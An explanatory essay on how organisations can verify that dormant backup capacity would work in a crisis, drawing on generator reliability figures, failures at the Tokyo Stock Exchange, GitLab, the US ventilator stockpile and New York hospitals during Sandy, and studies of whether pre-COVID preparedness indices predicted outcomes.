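# Verifying that dormant fallback capacity would work in a crisis

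## What is dormant fallback capacity, and what counts as evidence that it works?

Fallback capacity is the people, equipment, stocks or procedures that an organisation keeps so that it can continue a service when the normal way of providing it fails. Examples include standby generators, reserve ships, pandemic stockpiles, backup data centres, and staff who could do by hand a job that software now does. Much of this capacity is dormant, meaning that normal operation does not use it, so ordinary work does not show whether it functions. For example, a hospital's standby generator can be broken for weeks before anyone finds out.

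A hospital generator is a good first example because engineers have measured how often such machines fail. When grid power fails, an automatic transfer switch detects the loss, the diesel engine starts from cold, and the switch connects the hospital's critical circuits to the generator. *Generator* (2016), a guidance note from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives the limit for this whole sequence as 10 seconds. The generator must then carry the load until grid power returns, which might take twenty minutes or two weeks.

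### Why dormancy hides faults

People notice faults in equipment they use every day, usually because the service stops. Dormant equipment gives them no such signal. Standby generators usually run for less than 100 hours a year, according to Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). A fault that develops in the other 99% of the year has no visible effect. It is a hidden failure, one that stays unknown until the next demand. (A demand is any occasion, whether a test or a real emergency, on which someone calls on the fallback.)

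Dormancy also distorts reliability statistics. Engineers often express reliability as the average time between failures. Calendar hours and running hours are the same for equipment that runs all day, but they differ greatly for a standby generator. Data that the US Army Corps of Engineers gathered from sites in the United States and Canada show one failure per generator about every 31,500 calendar hours, or roughly three and a half years. Marqusee and Stringer estimate that a well-maintained generator fails about once in every 1,100 hours of running. The calendar figure implies a 99% chance that a generator would get through a two-week blackout, while the running figure implies about 74%, before any allowance for a failed start. In *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020) reject the industry's standard reference data for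 this purpose, partly because the annual number of failures depends on how often anyone tried to run the machine.

Regular use also seems to help the machines themselves. In a separate comparison of diesel and gas generators, NREL rated units that also run for other purposes as more reliable than units kept only for backup, because they run more often.

### Four claims in one

To say that a generator "would work" is to make four claims at once:

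1. Availability: it exists and is fit for service on the day.
2. Start: it comes on in time.
3. Output: it delivers enough.
4. Endurance: it lasts as long as the need does.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Marqusee and Stringer's formula for the probability that a generator is still running *t* hours into an outage keeps them apart:

S(t) = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M)

Here A is the share of the year in which the unit is not down for repair or maintenance, F is the fraction of attempted starts that fail, and M is the average running time before a failure. The last factor assumes that the failure rate stays constant while the engine runs. For a well-maintained diesel generator, A is 99.5%, F is about 1% and M is about 1,100 hours. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the chance that the generator is available, starts and runs that long is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.74, or 73%, and nearly all the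 risk is that it fails after starting.

The 73% is rough. Marqusee and Stringer say M could be anywhere from 800 to 2,400 hours, which gives a range of about 65% to 86%. Poor maintenance makes a much larger difference. A survey of badly maintained generators in Hong Kong found an M of only 61 hours, and such a generator is more likely than not to fail within two days.

The formula accounts for output through the definition of "failure", since reliability has to refer to some minimum performance. This minimum service level is the quantity, quality and speed of service that the fallback must deliver. The organisation should set it before running a test. Otherwise it might record a success for a generator that lights the corridors but cannot power the ventilators.

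In the formula, A counts only known repair and maintenance hours as downtime, so a generator with a hidden failure counts as available until somebody tries to start it. The formula also leaves out fuel supply and the wiring between the generator and the wards. ABC7 New York reported that during the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, generators at some New York City hospitals malfunctioned or overheated, and fuel ran out too quickly.

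CBS News' *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?* reported that before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York University's Langone Medical Center had seven generators for its patient-care areas, all only a few years old and on higher floors, and a fuel tank in a watertight vault. But ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement* explained that some of the circuits distributing the generators' power were in the basement, which flooded. An eighth generator would not have solved that problem, which is an example of a common-cause failure, where one event or shared dependency disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Such failures are the main reason why counting backups can mislead.

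### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence about fallback capacity falls into two broad classes. Paper readiness is what appears in plans, inventories, self-assessments or scores. Demonstrated readiness is what people have shown by performing in a test or a real event. The first three rows of the table are evidence of paper readiness, and a tabletop exercise is a borderline case.

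| Evidence | What happens | Claims it bears on | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Someone sets down what staff and equipment would do | Availability, as an intention | Whether the equipment exists in working order, and all the rest |
| Self-assessment | The organisation rates its own readiness | Availability, plus the owner's opinion of the other three | Anything the owner has not tried, and the owner's candour |
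| Outside document review | A reviewer reads plans, inventories and maintenance logs | Availability, and past starts if the logs are accurate | Present condition |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants say what they would do and operate nothing | Start and endurance, where these depend on people knowing their roles | All equipment, and speed under pressure |
| Announced operational test | Staff run the fallback on a date they know | All four, up to the load and duration of the test | Condition on an ordinary day, heavier loads, longer outages |
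| No-notice drill | Staff learn of the test, and ideally of its target, only when it begins | Availability and start on an ordinary day | Output and endurance, if the drill is short or light |
| Live failover test | Operators move a working service onto its backup and run it there | All four, under real load | Disaster conditions, and outages longer than the test |
| Real event | Normal supply fails and the fallback has to take over | All four, in the conditions of that event | Different or worse events |

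Analysts can easily collect paper evidence for many bodies at once and turn it into a preparedness index, a score that ranks countries or organisations on capacities that the compilers think matter in an emergency. But a reviewer can check only what somebody has thought to list, and even on-site inspections have this weakness. ProPublica's *Why Do Hospitals Generators Keep Failing* recounts that before Sandy, Mayor Michael Bloomberg told New Yorkers that city health teams were at the hospitals making sure that the generators worked and had fuel. Langone then had to evacuate all 215 of its patients, though inspectors who looked only at its generators and fuel would have had good reason to be confident.

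Tabletop exercises can expose a contradiction in a plan, or a job that two departments each thought the other would do, but they cannot show that the fallback itself runs. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), says they are used to generate discussion, raise awareness and "validate plans and procedures". That last phrase is easy to read as promising more than a discussion can deliver. FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), advises organisers to remind participants that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, which is sensible for teaching but rather unhelpful for measurement.

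The labels on more ambitious exercises also need careful reading. FEMA classes a "functional exercise" as operations-based and runs it in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated, so a hospital could complete one without starting an engine. In a full-scale exercise, staff may actually mobilise and deploy, but this takes more preparation. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows planning and training time increasing as organisers exercise more capabilities.

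The rules for testing generators in US hospitals show how much an announced operational test can cover. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Inspection and Testing of Emergency Generators*, staff test each generator 12 times a year by simulating a loss of power and starting the engine from cold. A diesel unit must run for at least 30 minutes, normally at 30% or more of its rated output. Every three years, staff run a longer test at the same minimum load, which need not exceed four hours. The Joint Commission treats a monthly test as invalid if staff warm up the engine before transferring the load to it, because they could not do so in a real blackout.

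This is decent evidence that a generator is available and will start. Surprisingly, though, the 10-second limit does not apply in the monthly test; hospitals that miss it then must have a process for confirming once a year that they can meet it. The evidence on output is weaker, because a hospital whose emergency load is 80% of the generator's rating could pass every required test without the generator ever carrying that load. The tests provide very little evidence of endurance. If the failure rate is constant, a generator as unreliable as the Hong Kong ones would, once started, complete a half-hour run more than 99% of the time and the four-hour test about 94% of the time, but it would have almost no chance of lasting through a two-week blackout.

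Hospital managers also choose the date and hour of the monthly test, typically to disrupt work as little as possible. Staff who know the date can charge the battery the day before. Likewise, a reserve ship's owner who knows when inspectors will call for the ship can send mechanics aboard the week before. A no-notice drill removes that opportunity, so its result is better evidence of the fallback's condition on an ordinary day.

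A live failover test adds the real workload, which brings real risk. Handbook commentary quoted by the Minnesota Department of Health warns against assuming that cutting a hospital's main power supply is the best test of its generators, because staff might be unable to restore normal power. The people who would do a job by hand are also a fallback, and similar tests apply to them. Their unaided performance is how well they do the task without the automated or AI tool they normally use. In an AI-off test, an organisation removes specified AI systems from a service for a set time and checks whether the service still meets its minimum level.

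Real events come last in the table because nobody has arranged them to be survivable. People can still generalise too far from them, since an event is good evidence only about similar events. ProPublica reported that NYU officials were not worried by the surge forecast for Sandy because Hurricane Irene had not flooded any part of the hospital the year before.

For similar reasons, the order in the table is only a rule of thumb. Which evidence is better depends on which of the four claims is in doubt. For example, an announced 48-hour run at full load is better evidence of endurance than a surprise drill that ends after ten minutes.

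### Fantasy documents

A written plan is the weakest kind of evidence that fallback capacity works, and the kind that organisations most readily show to outsiders. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke argued that some plans for rare disasters exist mainly to be shown. He called a plan a fantasy document if it had no real chance of succeeding but still served the organisation and the public as a symbol of control, order and stability. His examples include companies' plans for cleaning up oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, drawn up before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Another is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which laid out lines of command and means of transport, though members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

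Clarke and Perrow's article on the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station helps to explain how such plans come about. Planners have little or no experience of the event, so nothing corrects their assumptions and the plans are often wildly unrealistic. The organisation also needs a plan so that it can justify an increasingly complex system to itself and others. On this account nobody has to be lying, because the managers may be as reassured by the plan as the public is.

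Other writers are more sympathetic to planners. Eriksson and McConnell, in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, point out that poor planning does not automatically lead to a poor response, since planners can foresee only some of the many things that shape one. They see value in contingency planning, but warn against expecting too much of it or rushing to vilify planners when preparations fall short. US Marine Corps doctrine, as Steven Donnell summarises it in *On Planning*, goes further and holds that planning matters more than the plan, because people who plan come to understand the situation and can then decide faster. *Against Implementation*, an essay on urban planning, argues that plans nobody carried out were still worthwhile because they shaped later plans and decisions. That argument applies poorly to emergencies, where nobody has decades to pick up an unused idea.

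The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Clarke is criticising what a plan proves to an audience, while the defence concerns how planning helps the people who take part. A hospital team could learn a great deal from writing an evacuation plan that it abandons in the first hour, but the plan would still be no evidence that the generator starts. Not every untested plan is a fantasy in Clarke's sense, since blackouts are common and a hospital that doubts its generator can test it by running it for a day. His criticism is strongest where a full rehearsal is nearly impossible, as with nuclear war or a very large oil spill, and the public has little to judge by except documents.

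## How does standby capacity fail without anyone noticing?

Most organisations with fallback capacity own real equipment that they could switch on. This equipment can still be useless when they need it, even if a manual, contract or inventory describes it as ready. The cases below show six ways this happens.

### A setting that nobody had exercised

On 1 October 2020, a faulty memory card stopped auction trading in shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day. Many servers in the exchange's trading system, arrowhead, needed files kept on a shared storage device. A second device was on standby, and the exchange's written requirement was to switch to it within 30 seconds. The switch took more than two hours and twenty minutes, and engineers had to force it by hand.

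Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020) explains why. Its committee consisted of the group's own independent outside directors, who relied on the exchange's account of the day's events but judged the causes for themselves. The backup device could take over in two ways:

- Standard takeover: each device regularly signals to the other that it is running. If the signals stop, the other device takes over 15 seconds later.
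- Immediate takeover: a failing device sends a "panic" message, and the other device takes over at once.

A setting called "On Panic" controlled the immediate takeover, and on arrowhead it was set to "False". According to the manual, this turned off the immediate takeover and left the standard one working. In practice, "False" also cancelled the standard takeover if a panic message arrived before the regular signals stopped. The failing device sent its panic message first, so the backup did nothing.

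The setting had once been correct. In the first version of arrowhead, launched in 2010, the storage devices defaulted to "False" and behaved as the manual described. The supplier later changed the devices' behaviour and made "True" the default, but did not update the manual's description of "False". Fujitsu, which built arrowhead and sold the devices to the exchange, tested the default setting on real equipment but checked the other setting only on paper. The exchange reviewed Fujitsu's design against the same outdated manual. Repeating these paper checks could not have revealed the error, because they only compared one document with another.

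Fujitsu and the exchange had also tested the switchover before the third version of arrowhead went live in November 2019. They cut off the regular signals, and the backup took over. They believed that this covered the loss of a device, but it did not cover a device that sends a panic message before its signals stop. To find the fault, they would have had to make a device fail in a way that triggered this message, using the live system's settings. The committee put most of the blame on Fujitsu but thought that the exchange should have required such a test.

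The failed switchover also exposed a second hidden failure. The exchange's backup method of halting trading needed a file on the storage device that had just failed. Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020) acknowledged that it had no contingency plan for halting trading without that device. At 8:54 staff cut the network connection to brokers instead. Arrowhead kept running, and from 9:00 it matched the orders it had already received, so the exchange had to declare those trades invalid.

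Engineers got the second storage device working at 9:26. By then, reopening the market meant restarting arrowhead and asking brokers to resend their orders. Nobody had tried this, even in a test environment, and brokers accounting for only about 38% of trading by value could have taken part. Given this, the exchange's decision to stay closed looks reasonable, and the committee thought so too. Changing a setting from "False" to "True" fixed the original fault.

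### A protective process that stopped silently

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair the company's standby database accidentally deleted files from the main one. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

On paper, GitLab had several kinds of protection. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what had become of each:

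- A standby database received a continuous copy of the main one. The copying had failed that evening, and engineers had wiped the standby in order to rebuild it.
- A daily job made a backup file and sent it to online storage. The storage folder was empty.
- The company's cloud provider could take daily snapshots of whole disks. GitLab used these for other servers but had never turned them on for the database servers.
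- Another daily snapshot supplied the company's test system with realistic data. This one worked, although GitLab had not designed it for recovering from disasters.

GitLab's empty backup folder is the clearest case of a silent stop. The backup job ran on a server with no database, so the software could not detect GitLab's database version and defaulted to an older one. The older backup tool could not read the newer database and stopped with an error. The job sent an email about each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff therefore saw no warnings, just as if every backup had succeeded. A daily confirmation of success would have been safer, because staff could have noticed when it didn't arrive.

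GitLab recovered largely through luck. About six hours before the accident, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot for the test system as part of the same database work. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of about six. The loss still affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks.

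A regular restore test would have revealed all this. In such a test, someone loads last night's backup onto a spare machine, checks that the data is there and records how long the job took. The first attempt would have exposed the empty folder, and a timed restore from the snapshot would have exposed the slow disks. GitLab said the backups went untested because nobody was responsible for testing them. Having several backup methods may have made this worse. The company left cloud snapshots off for its database partly because it assumed, also without testing, that its other methods were enough.

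### Stores that decay when maintenance lapses

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, manages the Strategic National Stockpile (SNS), a federal reserve of medicines and medical equipment, including ventilators. According to ASPR's undated web page *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, a contractor services every ventilator once a year, although the manufacturer recommends servicing only every two years.

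In spring 2020, President Trump repeatedly said that the government was holding 10,000 ventilators in reserve. On 1 April, *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 2020) revealed that another 2,109 were unavailable. Vyaire, which had been maintaining some of the ventilators, lost its contract in late August 2019 and protested when the government gave a broader one to Agiliti. The government then told Agiliti not to start work. Contract records published by ProPublica show that Agiliti's contract took effect on 24 January 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading. Agiliti's chief executive told the Times that he did not know who, if anyone, had been responsible for the machines in between.

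It is less clear how much damage the five-month gap did. In *The federal government had faulty ventilators. Then the coronavirus hit*, an unnamed source told CNN that the government could not send the machines out because of the lapse. But the Times noted that nobody knew whether the faults were older than the lapse. If the manufacturer's two-year interval is adequate, missing five months should not ruin a ventilator serviced the year before. California said 170 of its ventilators arrived broken, while federal officials said only the external batteries had problems. A Vyaire executive said machines were not turning up "truly or fundamentally broken", though they had probably not been maintained. Colorado Politics' *Gardner calls for investigation of inoperative ventilators* (2020) reported that Senator Cory Gardner asked the HHS inspector general to find out how long the machines had gone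 without maintenance.

A ventilator with a flat battery or a missing hose is easy to repair, but it cannot help a patient who needs it within the hour. An inspector could have found such problems in an afternoon by opening a random sample of boxes and running each ventilator for a few hours with only the parts packed beside it. The sample should come from machines the contractor has marked as ready, since the government had already shipped the ventilators that caused complaints in California. Service records would not have been enough, because a hose can go missing or a battery can run down after the technician has signed the form.

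Stockpiled goods can also decay with age. According to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the stockpile held about 12.5 million N95 respirator masks in January 2020, and many turned out to be expired and unusable. Rarely practised skills can fade too, but a warehouse inspection will not show that.

### A backup with the same weakness as the main system

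CBS News reported that when Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012, Bellevue, like NYU Langone, was a hospital close to the East River with generators on high floors but fuel pumps and tanks in the basement. Both hospitals had strengthened this equipment against floods within the previous few years. Retrofit Magazine's *Learning from Facilities Impacted by Sandy* reported that about 7 million gallons of water entered Bellevue's basements through two loading-dock ramps. The water knocked out all 32 lifts and the fuel pumps for the emergency power system. The hospital was out of service for three months.

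Accounts of what failed at Langone differ. ProPublica pointed to circuits that distributed the generators' power. The New York City Health Department says water got into the fuel pumps' safety circuits, which shut the generators down. The ninth-floor newborn intensive care unit was warm and dry when the hurricane arrived but still had to evacuate.

Officials had known about this risk in general terms. In ProPublica's *In Hurricane's Wake, Decisions Not to Evacuate Hospitals Raise Questions*, the commissioners who decided on evacuations before Hurricane Irene in 2011 said they had feared an eight-foot storm surge could knock out hospitals' backup power. But a hospital engineer cannot tell from a general fear of flooding which pump will fail, or at what water level. Irene did less damage than expected, so it did not reveal this either.

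Routine generator tests could not show whether a generator would work in a flood, because staff run them with a dry basement. They can also miss more ordinary faults. According to an official report quoted by ProPublica, hospitals had followed state and accreditation standards when testing the generators that malfunctioned in the 2003 blackout.

Some hospitals did not do even the routine generator tests properly before Hurricane Sandy. The Washington Examiner's *Hospitals struggled during Sandy, report says* describes a study of the storm by the HHS inspector general. In the three years before Sandy, surveyors had cited 47 hospitals for problems with their utilities, including several that tested generators too rarely or in the wrong way. During the storm, nearly half of the hospitals had electrical problems, and half of those that lost power had trouble with their backup generators. In many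 cases, surveyors had already recorded the same problems in their citations.

In a better test for flooding, engineers choose a water level, trace the whole system from the fuel tank to the sockets on the wards, and mark everything below that level. They then run the generators with the marked equipment switched off. The tracing costs little and would probably have been enough to show that the fuel pumps were at risk. Switching off the equipment is risky in an occupied hospital, so that step might have to wait until a building is empty or newly finished.

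Checks also have to cover what the standby system needs from outside the building. HCO News' *Study Reports Critical Challenges Hospitals Faced During Sandy* (2014) said that fuel shortages substantially affected patient care at 29 hospitals. Petrol stations in the area often had fuel but could not pump it because they had no backup generators. A hospital that planned to buy more fuel during a blackout was therefore relying on the same electricity grid that its generators were meant to replace.

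### Capacity that has never run at full scale

Some fallback capacity works when people use a little of it and fails when they need all of it. One example is Emergent BioSolutions' vaccine plant in Baltimore. From 2012 the US government paid the company to have the plant ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the plant made two vaccines at once, one for Johnson & Johnson and one for AstraZeneca. In early 2021 it emerged that workers had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, spoiling up to 15 million doses.

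The contract and the building were not evidence that the plant's staff could make two vaccines side by side, in large quantities, without mixing them. Small batches of one product would not have shown this either. The plant needed a rehearsal at the full planned volume, with both production lines running and outside inspectors deciding whether each batch was fit to use. That would have been expensive, and without an emergency there might be no use for the product. But a government that pays for standby capacity and never for a full production run will not discover this fault until an emergency.

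Simple shortages are easier to detect. The Senate committee's report compares the stockpile's 12.5 million masks with an estimated need of 350 million a month, so the masks would have lasted about a day even if none had expired. In August 2019, a four-day federal exercise called Crimson Contagion, based on an imagined influenza pandemic, found that manufacturers could not meet American demand for protective equipment and that other countries would keep their supplies for themselves. These findings were right but came too late for anyone to fix the problem. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) notes that ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the first US cases of COVID-19 appeared.

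The inspector general's audit also shows that a fallback can start well and still deliver too little. The inspector general judged the stockpile effective at distributing what it had. In March 2020, staff followed their procedures and sent out about 90% of the relevant stock in three shipments within two weeks, but this still could not meet demand. The stockpile would have done well in a drill that measured only how quickly the lorries left the warehouse.

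### One reserve promised to several users

Several organisations may each count on the same reserve. Each plan can look sound to an auditor who reads only that plan, since the reserve is real and large enough for any one of them. But it may be too small if they all need it at once.

Ventilators in 2020 are a fairly close example. The inspector general found that states had not kept their own stockpiles of medical supplies, and the Times reported that they asked for tens of thousands more ventilators than the roughly 9,400 in the federal stockpile. Illinois asked for 4,000 and got 450. The governor of Connecticut said his state's ventilators had been "all set to come" until the Federal Emergency Management Agency sent them somewhere it considered more urgent. That may well have been the right decision, but Connecticut could no longer count them as its own. Sandy had caused similar trouble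 on a smaller scale. According to NJHA's *OIG Report Examines Hospitals' Response During Superstorm Sandy* (2014), hospitals reported problems working with others over fuel, transport and beds.

To check whether several plans together claim more than a reserve can supply, an auditor can collect every plan that names the reserve and add up the claims. A joint exercise in which all the users ask for their share on the same morning would also show who decides between them and how long the decision takes.

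### Which of these faults would more testing find?

Hidden failures fall into two groups that need different remedies. In the first, almost any genuine test would find the fault, but nobody ran one or the last one was too long ago. GitLab's empty backup folder and the stockpile's neglected ventilators belong to this group. Testing more often helps because it shortens the time a fault can stay hidden.

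In the other group, the backup passes the usual test however often people repeat it. Tokyo's engineers could have cut off the regular signals every week, and hospital staff could have started their generators every day, without learning anything about panic messages or floods. More tests of the same kind might even do harm by making everyone more confident. Finding these faults takes imagination as well as diligence, because the organisation has to work out how its main system could fail and design a test for each possibility.

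| Mechanism | Case | Would repeating the usual check find it? | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting that nobody has exercised | Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2020 | No | Make a device fail so that it sends a panic message, using the live settings |
| A protective process that stops silently | GitLab, 2017 | There was no regular check, but any attempt to restore would have found it | Restore last night's backup on a spare machine, and time it |
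| Stores that decay when maintenance lapses | Ventilators in the US stockpile, 2020 | Yes, if it involves running the machines | Run a random sample with only the parts in the box |
| A weakness shared with the main system | New York hospitals, 2012 | No | Trace everything below a chosen flood level, then run the generators without it |
| Capacity that has never run at full scale | Emergent BioSolutions, 2021 | No, if the usual runs are small | Produce at full planned volume on both lines, with outside inspection of each batch |
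| One reserve promised to several users | State requests for federal ventilators, 2020 | No, if each user checks alone | Add up all the claims, then have every user call on the reserve at once |

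## Did the preparedness rankings made before COVID-19 predict how countries performed?

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, three organisations published the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which ranked 195 countries by their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, but within months both were among the countries the pandemic hit hardest. The index is evidence of readiness on paper, and the pandemic let researchers compare it with what happened in nearly every country at once.

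Research findings changed as the data improved. Studies of deaths reported in 2020 found that countries with higher preparedness scores had done worse. Several later studies estimated unreported deaths, adjusted for the age of each population, or both, and found that higher scores went with lower mortality. Part of this link, perhaps most of it, exists because rich and well-governed countries tend to score highly.

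### How the index was built

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, produced the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries drew up six categories and divided them into 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators. Assessors then answered questions about each country to produce scores from 0 to 100, and a country with at least 66.7 points counted as "most prepared". *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of questions as 140.

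The table gives the 2019 scores of the two top-ranked countries and of New Zealand, which had very few COVID-19 deaths in the first months of the pandemic. World ranks are in brackets.

| Category | Approximate weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16% | 83.1 (1) | 68.3 (10) | 55.0 (27) |
| Detection and reporting | 19% | 98.2 (1) | 87.3 (6) | 36.7 (107) |
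| Rapid response | 19% | 79.7 (2) | 91.9 (1) | 58.1 (21) |
| Health system | 17% | 73.8 (1) | 59.8 (11) | 45.2 (32) |
| Compliance with international norms | 16% | 85.3 (1) | 81.2 (2) | 59.4 (39) |
| Risk environment | 13% | 78.2 (19) | 74.7 (26) | 77.2 (23) |
| Overall | 100% | 83.5 (1) | 77.9 (2) | 54.0 (35) |

The overall score is a weighted average of the six categories. The weights in the table are inferred from the scores, and they reproduce the overall results of these three countries, and of Iceland and Luxembourg, to within 0.2 points. The risk environment category, which covers political, social and economic conditions such as government effectiveness, has the smallest weight. It is the only category in which the United States was outside the top two.

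Assessors used only publicly available information, which let them treat 195 countries alike without any government's cooperation. However, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor*, acknowledge that the index may miss undocumented or unpublished capacities. The index could also overrate a government that published a thorough plan its staff could not carry out.

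The index's scores indicated that the world was unprepared. The average score was 40.2, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged 51.9. Fewer than 5% of countries reached the top tier for rapid response. Baum and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the index, credit it with this general warning, which proved correct.

### Two other assessments of the same capacities

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs two assessments that are easy to confuse with the GHS Index. Both concern the capacities that countries must maintain under the International Health Regulations of 2005.

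The first is the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which WHO launched after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 in West Africa. A country volunteers, and outside experts assess its capacities together with its own officials. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, report that more than 100 countries had taken part and more than 60 had gone on to write national action plans. WHO designed the JEE scores to find gaps for those plans to fill, not to compare countries. Another body, Prevent Epidemics, combined the separate ratings into the single overall score that researchers often use.

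The second is SPAR, a WHO questionnaire on which each government rates itself every year. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) explain in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that SPAR is meant to hold countries accountable for their obligations under the Regulations.

Countries assess themselves in the self-report, outsiders review documents for the GHS Index, and the JEE falls somewhere between the two. These assessments can give different impressions of the same countries. Maruta and Moyo (2022), in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, found that 42 African countries averaged 40% on the JEE and 32% on the GHS Index.

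### The first tests went badly

Abbey and colleagues compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, using figures for 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on four measures: cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand, and the share of known cases that had recovered. They then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first. The last five were, in order, the United States, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

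The correlation between this ranking and the GHS ranking was −0.41, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Countries that the index rated highly tended to do worse. Australia was one of the exceptions, ranking fourth in the world on the index and second in this comparison.

One day in May 2020 is a weak basis for judging countries, because the virus had reached some of them weeks before others. The recovery measure was even weaker, giving the United Kingdom and the Netherlands recovery rates below 0.5% and New Zealand a rate of 124%, so it clearly reflects record-keeping more than medical care. Abbey and colleagues acknowledged that it was of limited use. The index would still have predicted poorly without the recovery measure, since the United Kingdom also ranked 28th out of 36 on cases and 33rd on deaths.

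Baum and colleagues looked at more countries over a longer period. By 19 October 2020, the correlation between a country's GHS score and its reported COVID-19 deaths per head was 0.35, again in the wrong direction. This is a modest correlation: squaring it shows that the scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in death rates. They proposed ten factors to explain the failure:

- Three concern a country's circumstances. The index gave too little attention to geography and global connections, overlooked national context such as how centralised a government is, and took too little account of how well some poorer countries use their resources.
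- Three concern society. It did not examine inequality within countries, social security such as sick pay, or the ability of community groups to help.
- Two concern the design of the index. Baum and colleagues thought that it favoured the priorities of high-income countries and failed to assess health systems properly.
- Two concern government. The index overlooked political leadership, and it did not examine the gap between having a capacity and using it.

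The last of these matters most for fallback capacity in general. The United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political intervention kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using their expertise. Vietnam ranked only 50th but had few cases and deaths, which Baum and colleagues linked to its public health system.

These explanations are plausible, but Baum and colleagues proposed them when they already knew which countries had done well. They did not test whether an index with all ten factors would have predicted better. Their correlation also used reported deaths and did not adjust for age, and both choices turned out to matter a great deal.

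### Infections, fatality rates and trust

Bollyky and colleagues published a more careful test in The Lancet, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They examined separately how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. The number of infections depends mainly on controlling the spread, while the share who die depends more on treatment and on how vulnerable people are.

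They replaced official case counts with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that combined reported cases, hospital records, antibody surveys and deaths, and adjusted the results for under-reporting. They then removed the effects of conditions that governments could not readily change during the pandemic. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and national income; for fatality rates, age, income, smoking and average body mass. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in fatality rates.

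After these adjustments, neither the GHS Index nor the JEE, nor the components of either, had a meaningful association with infections or fatality rates. WHO's own interim assessment in April 2021 had also found no correlation between JEE scores and COVID-19 outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high ranking did not guarantee success and was not necessary for it, since countries such as Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low infection and fatality rates.

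Trust predicted countries' performance better than the rankings did. Countries where more people said that most others could be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries where people trusted the government. Trust between people accounted for about 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government for about 7.4%. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

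Trust may partly stand in for other conditions, since people trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption. Some countries had no survey data on trust. Trust had no association with fatality rates, and the background factors in the model left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. Other researchers see inequality as the better predictor. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that greater economic inequality predicted worse outcomes within and between countries. But Bollyky and colleagues found no statistically significant link between income inequality and either outcome they studied.

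### How under-reporting and age can reverse a correlation

Recorded COVID-19 deaths can make a well-prepared country look worse than it is. A country with good laboratories and reliable death certificates will record more of them. It also tends to be rich and therefore to have many old people, who are much more likely to die if infected.

For example, suppose three countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have preparedness scores of 80, 50 and 20. Suppose that a typical epidemic kills 1% of people aged 65 or over and 0.05% of everyone else. Alder has the oldest population, so we would expect it to have the most deaths. Suppose also that preparedness helps, so that Alder has 25% fewer deaths than expected for its age structure, Birch has the expected number, and Cedar has 50% more.

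| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected deaths per million | 2,400 | 1,450 | 880 |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,800 | 1,450 | 1,320 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Reported deaths per million | 1,710 | 870 | 132 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

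On reported deaths, Alder looks 13 times worse than Cedar. Counting every death reduces the gap to 36%. Only the last row, which also adjusts for age, shows that the best-prepared country did best.

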